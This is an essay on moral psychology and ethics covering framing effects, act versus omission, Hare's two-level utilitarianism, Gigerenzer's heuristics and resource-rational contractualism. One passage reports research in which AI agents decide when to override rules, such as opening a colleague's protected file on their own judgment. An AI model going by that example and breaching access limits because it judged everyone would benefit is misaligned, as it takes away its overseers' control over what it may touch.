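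Colombo reverses Horowitz's explanation. People who read "400 people will die" may see the programme as doing harm, while people who read "200 will be saved" may see it as doing good while allowing some harm. Their moral view of doing and allowing would then produce the reversal in their choices. This explanation fits the data at least as well as the standard account, but Colombo admits that if wording can change whether people see the same programme as doing or allowing harm, their intuitions about that distinction are less reliable than Kamm believes. Colombo answers that wording matters mainly in borderline cases, such as the disease problem.

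Mark van Roojen, in *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory* (1999), objects that Horowitz overlooks the role of reflection in moral thinking. People react to cases, but they also consider whether the difference they reacted to ought to matter. Kahneman and Tversky found that people who saw both versions of the disease problem still felt drawn to both answers, but wanted their answers to agree. Readers who see Foot's two rescues side by side mostly feel no such need to make their answers agree. This makes the rescues a poor match for the disease problem, though it doesn't prove those readers right.

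### Choosing a standard from the data

Even if Horowitz is right about what causes the reaction to the man on the road, she needs another premise to conclude that the reaction is a mistake, namely that people ought not to treat losses and missed gains differently. Prospect theory cannot supply that premise because it describes how people choose. In *Lecture 06*, Butterfill quotes Kumar and Campbell's more careful claim that studies can indicate that what accounts for two different responses "does not justify those responses". On this view, a psychologist can find the cause of the responses, but someone still has to argue that it is a bad reason for them.

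Elqayam and Evans object more generally to what they call normativism, the idea that human thinking reflects some normative system and that psychologists should measure and judge it by that system. They hold that evidence cannot decide between normative systems. A standard example of competing systems comes from Peter Wason's card task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are given the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other, and must choose the cards that could show the rule is false. In classical logic the answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose A and 4. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that this is a sensible way to gather information when the things the rule mentions are rare, as they usually are outside the laboratory.

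Oaksford and Chater's standard fits what people do, but Elqayam and Evans argue that calling it the right standard for that reason infers an "ought" from an "is". The fit supports a theory of how people choose cards, but not of how they should. Similarly, most people's refusal to drive over the man does not show that driving over him would be wrong. Elqayam and Evans would have psychologists describe how people think without grading it, as linguists describe a dialect without correcting its speakers.

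Defenders of evaluation can answer that the argument applies only to researchers who use the data to pick the standard. Baron instead defends his standard by reflecting on what norms are for, so he can score judgments by it without inferring an "ought" from an "is". This seems right, but the charge of error is then only as strong as his philosophical argument, which Quinn and Kamm reject.

Baron also has a practical reason to keep a standard. A psychologist who only wants to know how people think can do without one, but Baron wants to help people judge better, and nobody can design a course or a decision aid, or advise a hospital, without some idea of what "better" means. The comparison with linguistics is weakest here, because a dialect that drops its consonants does no harm, whereas parents who refuse a vaccine may leave their children at greater risk.

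The legal scholar Govind Persad, in *When, and How, Should Cognitive Bias Matter to Law?*, would allow both descriptive and normative research on bias, as long as researchers say which they are doing. Under one purely descriptive definition, a teacher who spends more time with her own students than with other teachers' students is biased, but nobody would want to correct her. Persad objects to legal writers who start with such a definition and end by recommending that the law change. He thinks even flawless experiments could not justify such a recommendation on their own.

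### Rules people hold on purpose

Ilana Ritov, who ran the vaccination studies with Baron, distinguishes heuristics, or mental shortcuts, from consciously held rules as sources of nonconsequentialist judgment in *Cognitive heuristics and deontological rules* (2005), her comment on Sunstein's argument that moral rules of thumb misfire. Heuristics in the usual sense operate without much awareness. For example, people who set a punishment know that they are outraged, but they probably don't know that their outrage determines the penalty. Opponents of cloning who say that people should not "play god", however, consciously hold a general rule and apply it deliberately. Ritov says the same of experts who reject the idea that companies should pay higher damages for kinds of wrongdoing that are harder to detect.

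People who use a shortcut are answering an easier question in place of a hard one, and they might be grateful if a critic corrected them. But a person who refuses on principle to cause the extinction of one species in order to save five has usually understood the figures. Ritov reports that people with such commitments prefer inaction even when they know that acting would have better results, so a critic who shows them the results again is unlikely to change their judgment.

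Ritov does not claim that the rules are correct, and she thinks some have grave consequences. She also allows that a rule may begin as an emotional reaction or as a generalisation from ordinary problems, which is how Baron thinks moral rules go wrong. People can hold an overgeneralised rule deliberately, so they may be mistaken even though, by her distinction, they are not taking a "shortcut".

Not everyone who distinguishes acts from omissions has a rule in mind. Cushman and Young (2011) use "principle" only for an explicit moral rule that guides judgment through deliberate reasoning. They hypothesise that the distinction affects moral judgment less directly, by changing what people think caused the harm and what they think the agent intended. If they are right, many subjects give the answer Quinn would give without having his reasons or any others. A philosopher's defence of the distinction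 would then supply a justification for their answers that they did not have themselves.

### What would count as a mistake

If subjects' reactions are stable, a patient philosopher can usually write a principle that fits them. According to a review of *Intricate Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kamm aims in most chapters to identify principles that reflect her own intuitions about hypothetical cases. If a new case doesn't fit a principle, she can refine it, so a critic may reasonably ask what could show that the intuitions were wrong.

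Kamm gives at least one clear example of a mistake. She thinks people who reverse their preferences in the disease problem misapply a distinction they accept, between doing harm and allowing it, because the wording keeps them from seeing that the official would only be allowing deaths under either description. Colombo points out that Kamm can say this only because she already has a definition of doing harm, roughly as imposing on someone's body or possessions. A definition based entirely on intuitions would have to account for the ones that wording produces too, so a definition that corrects intuitions can't rest on them alone.

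Defenders therefore also ask for a rationale, and they are suspicious of a pattern without one, however stable it is. Besides acts and omissions, Cushman and Young study whether people judge harm through physical contact more harshly than harm without it. If they do, few philosophers would want to make that a principle, because it is hard to say why touching someone should matter when everything else is equal. Quinn can at least explain why a person's authority over his own body should matter. Others would also consider reflection, and count as errors only the judgments that people would give up after thinking them through.

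A rationale for a moral distinction is useful here only if it doesn't assume that distinction. Kamm (2007), in *Intricate ethics*, mentions contractualism as a possible way to derive nonconsequentialist distinctions without relying so heavily on cases. But according to the same review, she then shows that Scanlon's version presupposes that the difference between doing and allowing matters. A consequentialist will raise a similar question about Quinn's appeal to rights, asking why the man on the road has a right to his life that the drowning person lacks. Quinn would answer that the drowning person has the same right, and that nobody violates it by saving five others.

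Someone could pass all of these tests while believing, calmly and consistently, that the suffering of foreigners hardly matters, and have a theory about loyalty to explain why. A nonconsequentialist or a utilitarian who wants to call him mistaken has to argue with him about that theory.

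## Judging moral rules by how well they work in practice

Someone who refuses to push the man off the footbridge is probably following a rule against killing, which she will also follow in many very different situations. A critic can therefore ask how well the rule serves people across all those situations, not just whether it gives the right answer in one. R. M. Hare, the source of Baron's Golden Rule argument, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer both judge the rule rather than individual answers. Hare does so as a utilitarian, while Gigerenzer doubts that maximising anything can be the standard for decisions in an uncertain world.

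### Hare's two levels

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare distinguishes two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people act on fairly simple principles they learned growing up, such as "don't kill" and "keep your promises", and feel guilty when they break one. At the critical level, they think as calmly and impartially as they can about which principles to hold and what to do when two conflict. Hare argues that critical thinking, done properly, is utilitarian, because it favours whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences, counted equally.

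He does not want people to think critically about every choice, because they are usually short of time and facts and are good at deceiving themselves. According to *Are Moral Judgments Rational?*, his example is adultery, where people do better by the utilitarian standard if they just follow the rule against it.

Utilitarian parents would therefore want their daughter to have a strong aversion to killing. She would feel it on the footbridge too, because an aversion that disappeared whenever killing seemed to save more lives would not stop her when she was mistaken. So a good utilitarian should feel resistance to killing one person to save five, and the feeling is not evidence against utilitarianism. For the same reason, Hare thinks bizarre cases are poor tests of intuitions. People need principles for the situations they are likely to meet, and the best principles for those may give bad answers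 in situations that almost nobody meets.

A real footbridge case would differ from the imaginary one in ways that favour the rule. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2026) point out in *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)* that the man might not land on the tracks, and that his body might not stop the trolley if he did. Pushing him could also weaken the general norm against killing, or make people afraid of footbridges. Someone who only compares one death with five could kill the man and save nobody.

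Thinking of a conviction as a useful device need not stop a person from holding it wholeheartedly. A mother may know that children generally do better when parents favour their own, and love hers no less. A more serious problem is that Hare has defended the feeling against pushing the man but not the refusal to push him. If pushing him really would have the best results, all things considered, it is the right act by Hare's critical standard, even if a decent person could hardly bring herself to do it.

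On a common version of rule-consequentialism, an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences, so refusing to push could be right even when pushing would do more good. A rule-consequentialist could therefore score the refusal as correct, whereas Hare would have to score it as a wrong act by someone with good dispositions.

### When breaking a rule pays

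Suppose an agent believes that he can save five people by breaking a rule and killing one. If he is right, he saves a net four lives. If he is wrong, one person dies for nothing. Each breach also costs *c*, measured in lives, because people lose trust in one another. For example, patients who have heard of surgeons killing for organs may stay away from hospitals. If the agent is right with probability *p*, the expected gain from breaking the rule is

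4*p* − (1 − *p*) − *c* = 5*p* − 1 − *c*.

Breaking the rule does more good than harm only if 5*p* is greater than 1 + *c*. If breaking it doesn't reduce trust (*c* = 0), *p* must be above 0.2. If the loss of trust is as bad as losing two lives (*c* = 2), *p* must be above 0.6. If *c* is 4 or more, breaking the rule never does more good than harm, even when the agent is certain to be right.

The relevant *p* is how often people in his position are right, which may be much lower than how sure they feel. Suppose agents who feel 90% sure are right only half the time. With *c* = 2, each of them expects to gain one and a half lives by breaking the rule, but the average breach loses half a life, so they would do better never to break it.

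With *c* = 0, however, the same agents gain one and a half lives per breach. Human error alone is therefore a weak defence of the rule in a case like this, since people would have to be wrong more than four times in five for obedience to save more lives. The defence also depends on the loss of trust, and it gets weaker as the stakes rise. If killing one person could save a hundred, the threshold with *c* = 2 would be only 0.03.

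So the rule is justified where people often misjudge the situation and others rely on them to keep it, but not where mistakes are rare and a breach does little further damage. In a typical sacrificial dilemma, the experimenter stipulates that *p* is 1 and leaves *c* unspecified. Subjects who refuse to push forgo a net saving of four lives in the story, but they may be following the rule that would save the most lives in practice.

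A finer rule, such as "don't kill unless you have at least a 60% chance of being right", would require people to judge their own reliability, probably while frightened or while someone they love is in danger. A rule-consequentialist has to compare rules as people would really apply them, so a crude rule can have better consequences than a finer one.

### Rules and their environments

In *Moral Satisficing* (2010), Gigerenzer starts from the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, people know every option, consequence and probability, so they can calculate the best choice. In a large world, some of these are unknown and events can surprise people. Gigerenzer argues that people in large worlds rely on heuristics, simple rules that ignore some of the available information, and that a heuristic is good or bad only in relation to the environment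 where people use it. In *Environments That Make Us Smart* (2007), Todd and Gigerenzer call the study of how heuristics fit their environments ecological rationality.

Ignoring information can make decisions better as well as easier. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method of calculating the best mix of investments, but when he saved for his own retirement he divided his money equally among the alternatives. According to the studies Gigerenzer cites, the equal split did better than Markowitz's method, even when the method had ten years of stock data. The method has to estimate how each investment will behave, and with limited data the estimates contain large errors, which the equal split avoids because it doesn't estimate anything. With 50 investments, Markowitz's method would need about 500 years of data to outperform the equal split.

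An investor who always split her money equally would count as biased in a laboratory task that gave her the true figures, but with real stocks she would do better than someone who calculated how to split it. Gigerenzer thinks moral rules may be similar. He criticises trolley problems for removing the uncertainty about what people could do and what would happen next.

But his argument from investment to morality is only an analogy. It fits best when someone has to estimate many consequences from little experience, like an official wondering whether a lie would prevent a panic. Clara's choice about the vaccine is a poor fit because she knows both death rates and only has to compare them. Hare's argument doesn't help her much either, since vaccinating her child is unlikely to damage anyone's trust. Baron would say that she is carrying a good rule too far.

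### Coherence and success

The tax experiment tested for coherence, since it compared people's judgments only with one another. Gigerenzer mainly judges a rule by how well it achieves some goal in a given environment. He uses coherence as a standard only where it serves a purpose, as it does in checking a mathematical proof.

Organ donation shows how the two tests can give different results. In one survey, 69% of Danes said they would be willing to donate an organ after death, but only about 4% were potential donors. In Sweden, 81% were willing and about 86% were potential donors. Gigerenzer argues that most people in both countries follow the same heuristic: do nothing if there is a default. Danes were not donors unless they opted in, while Swedes were donors unless they opted out. Only the Danes would look incoherent on a coherence test, but the match between the Swedes' attitudes and their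 donor status was a product of Swedish law.

It would also suggest the wrong remedy. The Dutch government sent out 12 million letters about organ donation in a country of 16 million people, with practically no effect. Gigerenzer recommends changing the default instead, so that the heuristic people already use leads to the result most of them say they want.

A rule that sounds fair can fail its own purpose in the wrong environment. Parents who divide their time equally among their children each day will give two children equal time over their childhoods. With three children, the middle one gets less even if the parents follow the rule perfectly, because the eldest and the youngest each have some years with fewer siblings at home.

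### What people learn from results

If people could learn from experience which rules work, their moral habits might adapt to their environment without help from any theory. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, tested part of this idea in four experiments with 2,328 participants. Each participant faced realistic dilemmas in which following a moral rule led to one choice and cost-benefit reasoning led to the other. Participants saw the outcome of each decision before facing the next dilemma.

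Over 13 choices, participants moved towards whichever strategy had produced better results. Computational models suggested that many of them had learned something general about rules or cost-benefit reasoning, not just which acts turned out well. *Learning from Consequences Shapes Reliance on Moral Rules vs. Cost-Benefit Reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the work, also found that the learning carried over to a questionnaire about agreement with utilitarianism.

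These results count against the idea that people are simply rule-followers or calculators by temperament. Cheung and colleagues also found that how much people rely on rules is independent of how much they rely on cost-benefit reasoning, so someone can rely heavily on both.

But the experimenters decided how each choice would turn out, and people seem to learn whatever the feedback rewards. *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* used arbitrary moral rules, unconnected to any existing strategy, and participants learned them within 30 trials. A society that praised cruelty could presumably teach people cruel rules in much the same way.

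Real life also gives worse feedback than these experiments. Someone who breaks a promise usually finds out whether it helped on that occasion, so she learns something about *p*. The loss of trust is harder to see because it is spread over many people and years. People who learn only from immediate results may therefore come to break rules too readily. What they learn also depends partly on whose outcomes they attend to. According to *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), UC Irvine's summary of a talk by Lieder, participants relied more on the strategy that had produced morally better consequences "in their view".

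### Rules as shortcuts to agreement

Levine, Chater and colleagues argue in *Resource-rational contractualism* (2024) that morality helps people with conflicting interests find arrangements that benefit all of them. Ideally, everyone affected would negotiate until they agreed. Since this usually takes too much time and effort, people use shortcuts. They can imagine how the negotiation would go, follow a rule that people would have agreed to for cases of that type, or add up everyone's welfare. On this theory, "deontological" and "utilitarian" thinking are both, in part, ways to approximate the negotiated agreement with less effort.

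Maximising total welfare doesn't always lead to the same result as bargaining. Suppose two people have to divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first has no reason to agree. The mathematician John Nash proposed that rational bargainers would maximise the product of their gains. If the first person gets *x* tokens, the product is *x* × 2(10 − *x*), which is largest when *x* = 5. The first person then gets $5 and the second gets $10, which both can accept even though the total is only $15.

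The theory also predicts when people should drop a rule. Someone might damage an absent neighbour's fence to save the neighbour's house from a fire. The rule forbids damaging other people's property, but the neighbour would obviously consent. Working this out takes effort, so it makes sense to do it mainly when a lot is at stake. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, found that people used a more effortful method and relied less on a general rule as the stakes rose. The evidence for language models was mixed.

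Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose building AI systems on the same principle. The system would choose the method of judgment with the highest expected value of

(Δ*u*₁ × Δ*u*₂ × … × Δ*u*ₙ) − *C*,

where each Δ*u* is one person's gain compared with not cooperating, and *C* is the cost of using the method. They tried a simple version on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a colleague it can't reach. In the easy half, following the rule and simulating a negotiation gave the same answer. In the hard half, everyone would benefit from a breach.

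Models told to follow rules used little computation and did well on the easy cases but badly on the hard ones. Models that simulated a negotiation got nearly everything right but used the most computation. Models that first had to choose between the two methods mostly kept to rules in easy cases and switched to negotiation more often in hard ones. But the researchers wrote both the cases and the correct answers, and used the contractualist ideal to settle the hard ones, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that ideal.

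Not everyone thinks a rational bargain is a moral one. In *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, Malter and Metcalfe asked people about two outcomes of rational bargaining, and over 80% judged one of them immoral. Someone who will starve without a deal will accept worse terms than someone who won't. Levine, Chater and colleagues acknowledge that many people think those with little or no bargaining power are still owed basic rights. In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd adds that the theory has trouble with moral judgments about animals and people not yet born, neither of whom can negotiate.

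### Success by what measure?

All these proposals need some way to tell whether a rule has worked. Gigerenzer says that one heuristic is better than another "as measured by some currency", and the choice of currency can change which heuristic is better. In the countries he discusses, the default greatly affects the share of people who are potential organ donors, which ranges from 12% in Germany, where people must opt in, to 99.9% in Austria, where consent is presumed. But he also cites an estimate that actual donation rates are only 25–30% higher on average in countries with presumed consent, after accounting for other factors.

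The problem is worse when measures of success reflect different values. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Research Report 2007–2008* lists creating a consensus among the goals of social decisions. By that measure, doing what one's peers do works very well. But Gigerenzer points out that imitation can lead people to give to charity or to discriminate against a minority. To say whether the rule works in a town that discriminates, someone has to decide how much the minority's welfare counts against the majority's harmony. That decision requires a theory of value, which the appeal to success seemed to avoid.

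Gigerenzer largely accepts this. He says his theory doesn't tell people what their moral goals should be, only how to reach them, and in *Moral intuition = fast and frugal heuristics?* (2008) he writes that heuristics "are not normative ideals". But he argues that maximising also fails as an ideal. The economist Richard Lipsey showed that when people can't meet one condition for an optimum, meeting more of the others doesn't necessarily bring them closer to the best result. So someone who can't do the full utilitarian calculation may do worse by attempting most of it. But this is an objection to a method of deciding, so a utilitarian can still compare the results of different methods by how much welfare they produce.

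Defenders of ecological rationality have better replies. One is to measure success by people's own goals. Most Germans say they approve of organ donation but few sign a donor card, so a critic can say, without relying on her own values, that the default heuristic fails them, as with Ben in the vaccine example. This stops working when the parties have different goals, as Clara and Baron do. Another reply is that one rule may do best on every plausible measure. The equal split beat Markowitz's method on several financial criteria, so investors didn't have to agree on one. Similarly, a moral rule that led to deaths, seemed unfair and destroyed trust would be a bad rule on most theories. But in most disputed cases, a rule does well on some measures and badly on others.

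Hare openly uses the satisfaction of preferences as his measure. His two levels therefore give utilitarians a better account of moral rules, but give their opponents no new reason to accept utilitarianism. Quinn, for example, would say that the man on the road has a right to his life whether or not killing him would reduce trust. Contractualists also use a measure, but theirs is agreement rather than the sum of welfare. Levine, Franklin and colleagues note that a utilitarian could use the same scheme, in which shortcuts stand in for ideals that take more effort to apply. An agent can use the scheme to decide how much effort to spend on approximating a standard, but not to choose the standard.

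### Agents with more time and information

The theories give different advice to an agent that can think longer and knows more than a person. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge, superhuman powers of thought and no human weaknesses. It would have no use for intuitive principles and could think critically about every choice. In the example of the five and the one, better information raises *p*, perhaps close to 1, but doesn't remove *c*. People who can't check the archangel's reasoning might trust it less after each killing, however well it had calculated, and if *c* reached 4, the archangel would have to keep the rule too. An agent without perfect knowledge would need to know how reliable it was before it gave up the rule.

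For Gigerenzer, the answer depends on whether the agent has more data or more computing power. Markowitz's method already found the best answer its data allowed, so improving it would have taken five hundred years of data, with markets behaving the same way throughout, rather than extra computing time. An agent with vast experience of a stable environment should therefore calculate more than people do, but one facing something new may do better with a simple rule, however fast it can compute.

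Levine, Franklin and colleagues think a more capable agent should get closer to the agreement that a rule stands in for. They describe a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. On New Year's Eve, someone invites all the affected neighbours to a party, and they all consent to the noise. A police officer who doesn't know they consented would reasonably enforce the ban. A system that knew about the agreement and understood the ban's purpose could justify an exception.

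## Cases in which every major ethical theory agrees

Hare scores moral rules by how well they satisfy people's preferences, and Levine and her colleagues score them by what people would agree to. A critic who doesn't want to choose between such measures can restrict the word "bias" to judgments that are supported by no ethical theory that informed people still defend. In a theory-convergent case, all the main theories give the same verdict. Utilitarians, deontologists, virtue ethicists and contractualists would all condemn a nurse who ignores a patient's alarm and lets him die because she wants to finish a crossword. A judgment that excuses her is wrong by all four standards, so the critic can call it a bias without deciding which standard is right.

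Theorists who disagree about a verdict may still agree that some influence on it is irrelevant. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) gives the example of hearing a case described in a Scottish accent. Utilitarians and deontologists disagree about whether to push the man off the footbridge, but neither would change their answer because of the accent. If the accent changes a person's answer, at least one of her answers is wrong. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) point out that psychologists can't show that a moral judgment is justified, but can show that it is unreliable if it depends on something both sides consider irrelevant.

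### Where to look for agreement

The most secure candidate is a change of wording that leaves the options identical. When such a change alters people's judgments, psychologists call it a framing effect. Some changes of wording don't qualify because they also change the question. *Wording effects in moral judgments* found that people were more willing to call an act "wrong" than "blameworthy", but many theorists think an act can be wrong without being blameworthy.

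No major ethical theory makes the right verdict depend on the order in which someone reads the cases. Demaree-Cotton describes an experiment by Haidt and Baron in which Nick lies to a buyer, Kathy, about a defect in his car. When subjects read first that the two were strangers and then that they were friends, 88% thought the lie was worse between friends. In the opposite order, 66% did. The effect varies across trolley cases. In a study by Wiegmann and colleagues with only 25 people in each group, 32% said the trolley should not be turned when they read the most acceptable case first, and 68% when they read the least acceptable one first. Order made practically no difference to how many said the man should not be pushed (76% and 80%). Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found order effects in professional philosophers too.

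Every major ethical theory agrees that a bad smell in the room is irrelevant to whether a stranger acted wrongly, so if the smell affects the judgment, that effect is a bias. But the bias may be small. McDonald and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Landy and Goodwin that found such effects to be weaker than many moral psychologists claim.

Another candidate is applying a rule only when it suits oneself. Suppose a saleswoman argues for bonuses based on hours worked after a year when she worked the most, and for equal bonuses after a year when she worked the least. Both rules have defenders, but hardly anyone defends switching between them out of self-interest. A critic has to see both arguments to notice the switch, because each looks respectable alone.

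Some ethical theories support an option that is worse for someone and better for no one. Kant thought that islanders who were about to disperse should first execute the last murderer in their prison, even though this would protect nobody. Some egalitarians also see something good in taking a benefit from the better off when nobody else gains, though few think this is enough to justify it. The major theories agree in condemning such an option only if neither desert nor equality is at issue.

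### One disease, two descriptions

The disease problem is the standard example of a framing effect, and Horowitz used it against Quinn's defence of the distinction between doing and allowing harm. One group chose between programs A and B for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and the other chose between C and D. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) treats the effect as a violation of elementary requirements of consistency.

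| Program | Description | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 people will be saved | 72% |
| B | 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will be | 28% |
| C | 400 people will die | 22% |
| D | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 live, 400 die, so A and C are the same program. B and D are the same gamble. Anything a theory counts as relevant, such as the number of deaths, their distribution or the official's intentions, is the same under both descriptions. Anyone who thinks A is better than B must therefore think C is better than D.

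Each person saw only one description, so no one gave contradictory answers. But 72% chose the certain option when it was described by lives saved, and only 22% chose it when it was described by deaths. If the two groups were alike, at most 22% of people would choose it under both descriptions, so at least 50% would choose differently depending on the description.

This doesn't show which answer is wrong. Someone who especially dreads losing all 600 people can prefer the certain option under both descriptions, and someone who thinks it fairer for all 600 to share the same fate can prefer the gamble under both. A utilitarian who counts lives is indifferent, because the expected number of deaths is 400 either way.

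The charge of error is less straightforward if the two programs are equally good, because a person can then choose A under one description and D under the other without making a mistake, just as she can pick either of two identical tins of soup. *Are Moral Judgments Rational?* answers that a strong preference between the programs would conflict with treating all lives equally. But the percentages of subjects who chose each program don't measure how strong their preferences were, so some subjects may only have been breaking a tie.

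*Moral preference reversals* reports a similar inconsistency in sacrificial dilemmas, from six studies with 719 participants. When people rated one option at a time, they thought directly killing one person to save many was worse than indirectly killing one to save a few. When they compared the two, the order reversed. A deontologist may trust the separate ratings and a utilitarian the comparison, so both can agree that people made an error but disagree about which judgment was wrong.

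### A bonus for parents or a surcharge on the childless

The tax example goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked his students whether rich parents should get a larger child deduction than poor parents. They said no. He then pointed out that the tax code could instead treat a couple with children as the normal case and charge childless couples extra. When he asked whether the poor should pay as large a surcharge as the rich, they again said no.

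McCaffery and Baron (2003), in *Framing and Taxation*, tested this online with 49 people, who each judged the same tax bills described both ways. In the schedule Baron later used as his example, childless couples pay an extra $1,000 at an income of $25,000 and an extra $3,000 at $100,000, a ratio of three. People who say the surcharge takes too much from the poor and too little from the rich want that ratio above three. If the same people also say the bonus gives too much to the rich and too little to the poor, they want it below three.

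A theory of fairness may depend on what each couple pays, has left, needs or deserves. These are the same under both descriptions, so no such theory is consistent with both answers, though each answer is consistent with some theory. If the allowance should reflect what a child costs, and a child costs about the same in both families, the ratio should be one and the answer about the bonus is right. If childless couples should pay the same extra share of their income, the ratio should be four and the answer about the surcharge is right.

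The contradiction was less common than Baron's later summary suggests. He writes that most subjects gave each of the two answers, but for one-earner couples with and without children, 19 of the 49 subjects showed the full reversal and one showed the opposite pattern. For two-earner couples, 13 showed the reversal and one showed the opposite. Others may have shifted their answers without reversing them. McCaffery and Baron also report that an earlier survey by Traub of 219 employees of German firms did not find Schelling's effect.

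But people who make tax policy can show it. Kuehnhanss and Heyndels (2018), in *All's fair in taxation*, ran a similar experiment with local politicians. According to FREE Policy Briefs, the politicians granted a high-income couple an average of €132 when the difference was described as a benefit for having a child, and €368 when it was described as a tax on not having one.

### How large the effects are

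McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that compared positive and negative wordings of moral problems. They measured the effect by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. When different people read the two wordings, the average *d* was 0.50. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the journals, and correcting for this statistically reduced the average to 0.22. If half of one group favours an option, a *d* of 0.22 means that about 59% of the other group does, compared with about 69% for a *d* of 0.50. By a common conversion, the original disease experiment had a *d* of about 1.2, so it is a poor guide to the typical effect.

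The average also depends heavily on that one puzzle. Of 243 effect sizes, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from variations on it, such as versions with a different catastrophe. The variations averaged 0.53, but all the results from outside the original problem, including the variations, averaged 0.46. If each result counts equally, the 36 results from neither group averaged roughly 0.3, even before any correction for missing studies. There is therefore much less evidence about how wording affects judgments in other moral cases.

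Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated the disease problem and tests of a dozen other findings in 36 samples with 6,344 participants. In the disease problem, they replaced "the United States" with the name of each sample's country and dropped the word "Asian". The framing effect was among the ten findings that replicated consistently, and results differed little between online and laboratory participants, or between the United States and other countries.

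Demaree-Cotton reached a more reassuring conclusion, that about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same under a different order or wording. She inferred this from the studies in her review that found an effect of order or wording, in which the share of people making a given judgment changed by about 20 percentage points on average. McDonald and colleagues reject this inference. A 20-point difference means that at most 80% of judgments stayed the same, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 30% of people change their minds in one direction and 10% in the other, the difference between the groups is 20 points, although 40% of people have changed their minds.

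To find out how many people change their minds, researchers have to give the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four kinds of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and they argue that comparisons between groups alone can't give an accurate estimate. Andow adds in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing may affect how strongly someone holds a verdict even when the verdict stays the same.

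### What the wording tells a listener

The psychologist Craig McKenzie and his colleagues argue that two logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different information. People tend to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener can learn something about its history from the wording. Similarly, an official who says that 200 people will be saved may seem to be recommending the program, while one who says that 400 will die may seem to be warning against it. A listener with little other information could sensibly follow the apparent advice.

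She might also hear "200" as "at least 200". Program A would then save as many people as the gamble is expected to save, and perhaps more. If she hears program C as causing "at least 400" deaths, it is no better than the gamble and perhaps worse. Choosing A under one description and D under the other would then make sense on almost any theory.

McDonald and colleagues reply that researchers would have to examine this objection case by case, and that truly equivalent frames would still show unreliability. Both points are fair, but their only requirement for including an experiment was that its two wordings have the same expected value, which doesn't exclude hints. Their 0.22 may therefore partly reflect people who responded reasonably to what they thought the speaker meant.

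The objection has less force against the tax experiment, where the same people saw both descriptions and could work out every couple's bill. The word "surcharge" may still suggest disapproval of childlessness, and someone who cares what laws express could object to that. This might explain why McCaffery and Baron also found that people generally thought bonuses fairer than surcharges. It doesn't obviously explain why the same people would want a larger gap between rich and poor under one description than under the other.

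A small change of wording can alter the facts of a case. Nadelhoffer and Feltz found that 65% of people thought it permissible for "you" to turn the trolley, compared with 90% for "John". The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong counts this change of person as an irrelevant influence, but Demaree-Cotton doubts it, because readers know things about their own motives and abilities that they don't know about John's. A researcher would have to settle whether the two versions describe the same case before calling the difference a bias.

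### Which theories count

Aquinas, Hobbes and Kant would have agreed that people owe nothing directly to animals. Bentham would have disagreed, on the ground that animals can suffer. Today's theories could likewise agree because they all overlook something. Whether they agree also depends on which theories the critic leaves out. Ethical egoists think each person ought to do what is best for herself, so they might approve of the saleswoman's switch between rules. Few philosophers defend egoism, but the critic needs some reason for ignoring it, and anyone who weights theories by credence has to decide how much a single dissenting theory counts.

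Agreement is more secure when two cases differ only in wording. Almost all moral theorists accept that two acts can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way, and describing an act differently doesn't change the act. A newly invented theory would break the agreement only if it rejected that principle.

Cases like the nurse's are also too easy to reveal much about a judge, since thoughtful and mediocre judges will both condemn her. Paired descriptions of the same case avoid this problem because the tester can use the hardest dilemma available without knowing the right answer, and check only whether the two answers match. This is one reason researchers give paired frames to language models. But a judge who condemns every act in every dilemma would also pass. Demaree-Cotton notes that outside moral judgment, framing effects shrink or disappear when people have strong attitudes, so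 a fanatic may do better on such a test than someone who finds the case difficult.

### Pairs that only look equivalent

One way to tell whether two descriptions differ only in wording is to ask whether both could be true of a single event. "Saving the five" and "killing the one" can both describe one pull of the trolley lever, and Petrinovich and O'Neill found that people were more willing to pull it under the first description. The two endings of the story about John and the salad dressing can't both describe one dinner, because he recommends the dressing in one and says nothing in the other. An experimenter might still treat any difference in people's judgments as a framing effect, since John's intention and the harm are the same in both endings. But Baron and Quinn disagree about whether the difference between act and omission matters, so the matching outcomes are not enough to make the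 pair convergent.

Clara's refusal of the vaccine is harder to classify. It leaves her child at greater risk and, if the disease is not contagious, appears to benefit no one. Baron condemns it, and Quinn's theory gives Clara no obvious defence. But she holds that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, even when the same child bears both risks. Whether every major theory agrees in this case depends on whether her principle counts as a serious ethical theory or only as a worried parent's opinion.

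An auditor can test how consistently people distinguish acts from omissions without deciding whether the distinction matters morally. In one comparison from Haidt and Baron's research, 80% of people judged an act worse than an omission when they read about the omission first, but only 50% did when they read about the act first. Neither Baron nor Quinn would say that the moral difference between acts and omissions depends on which one a person reads about first.

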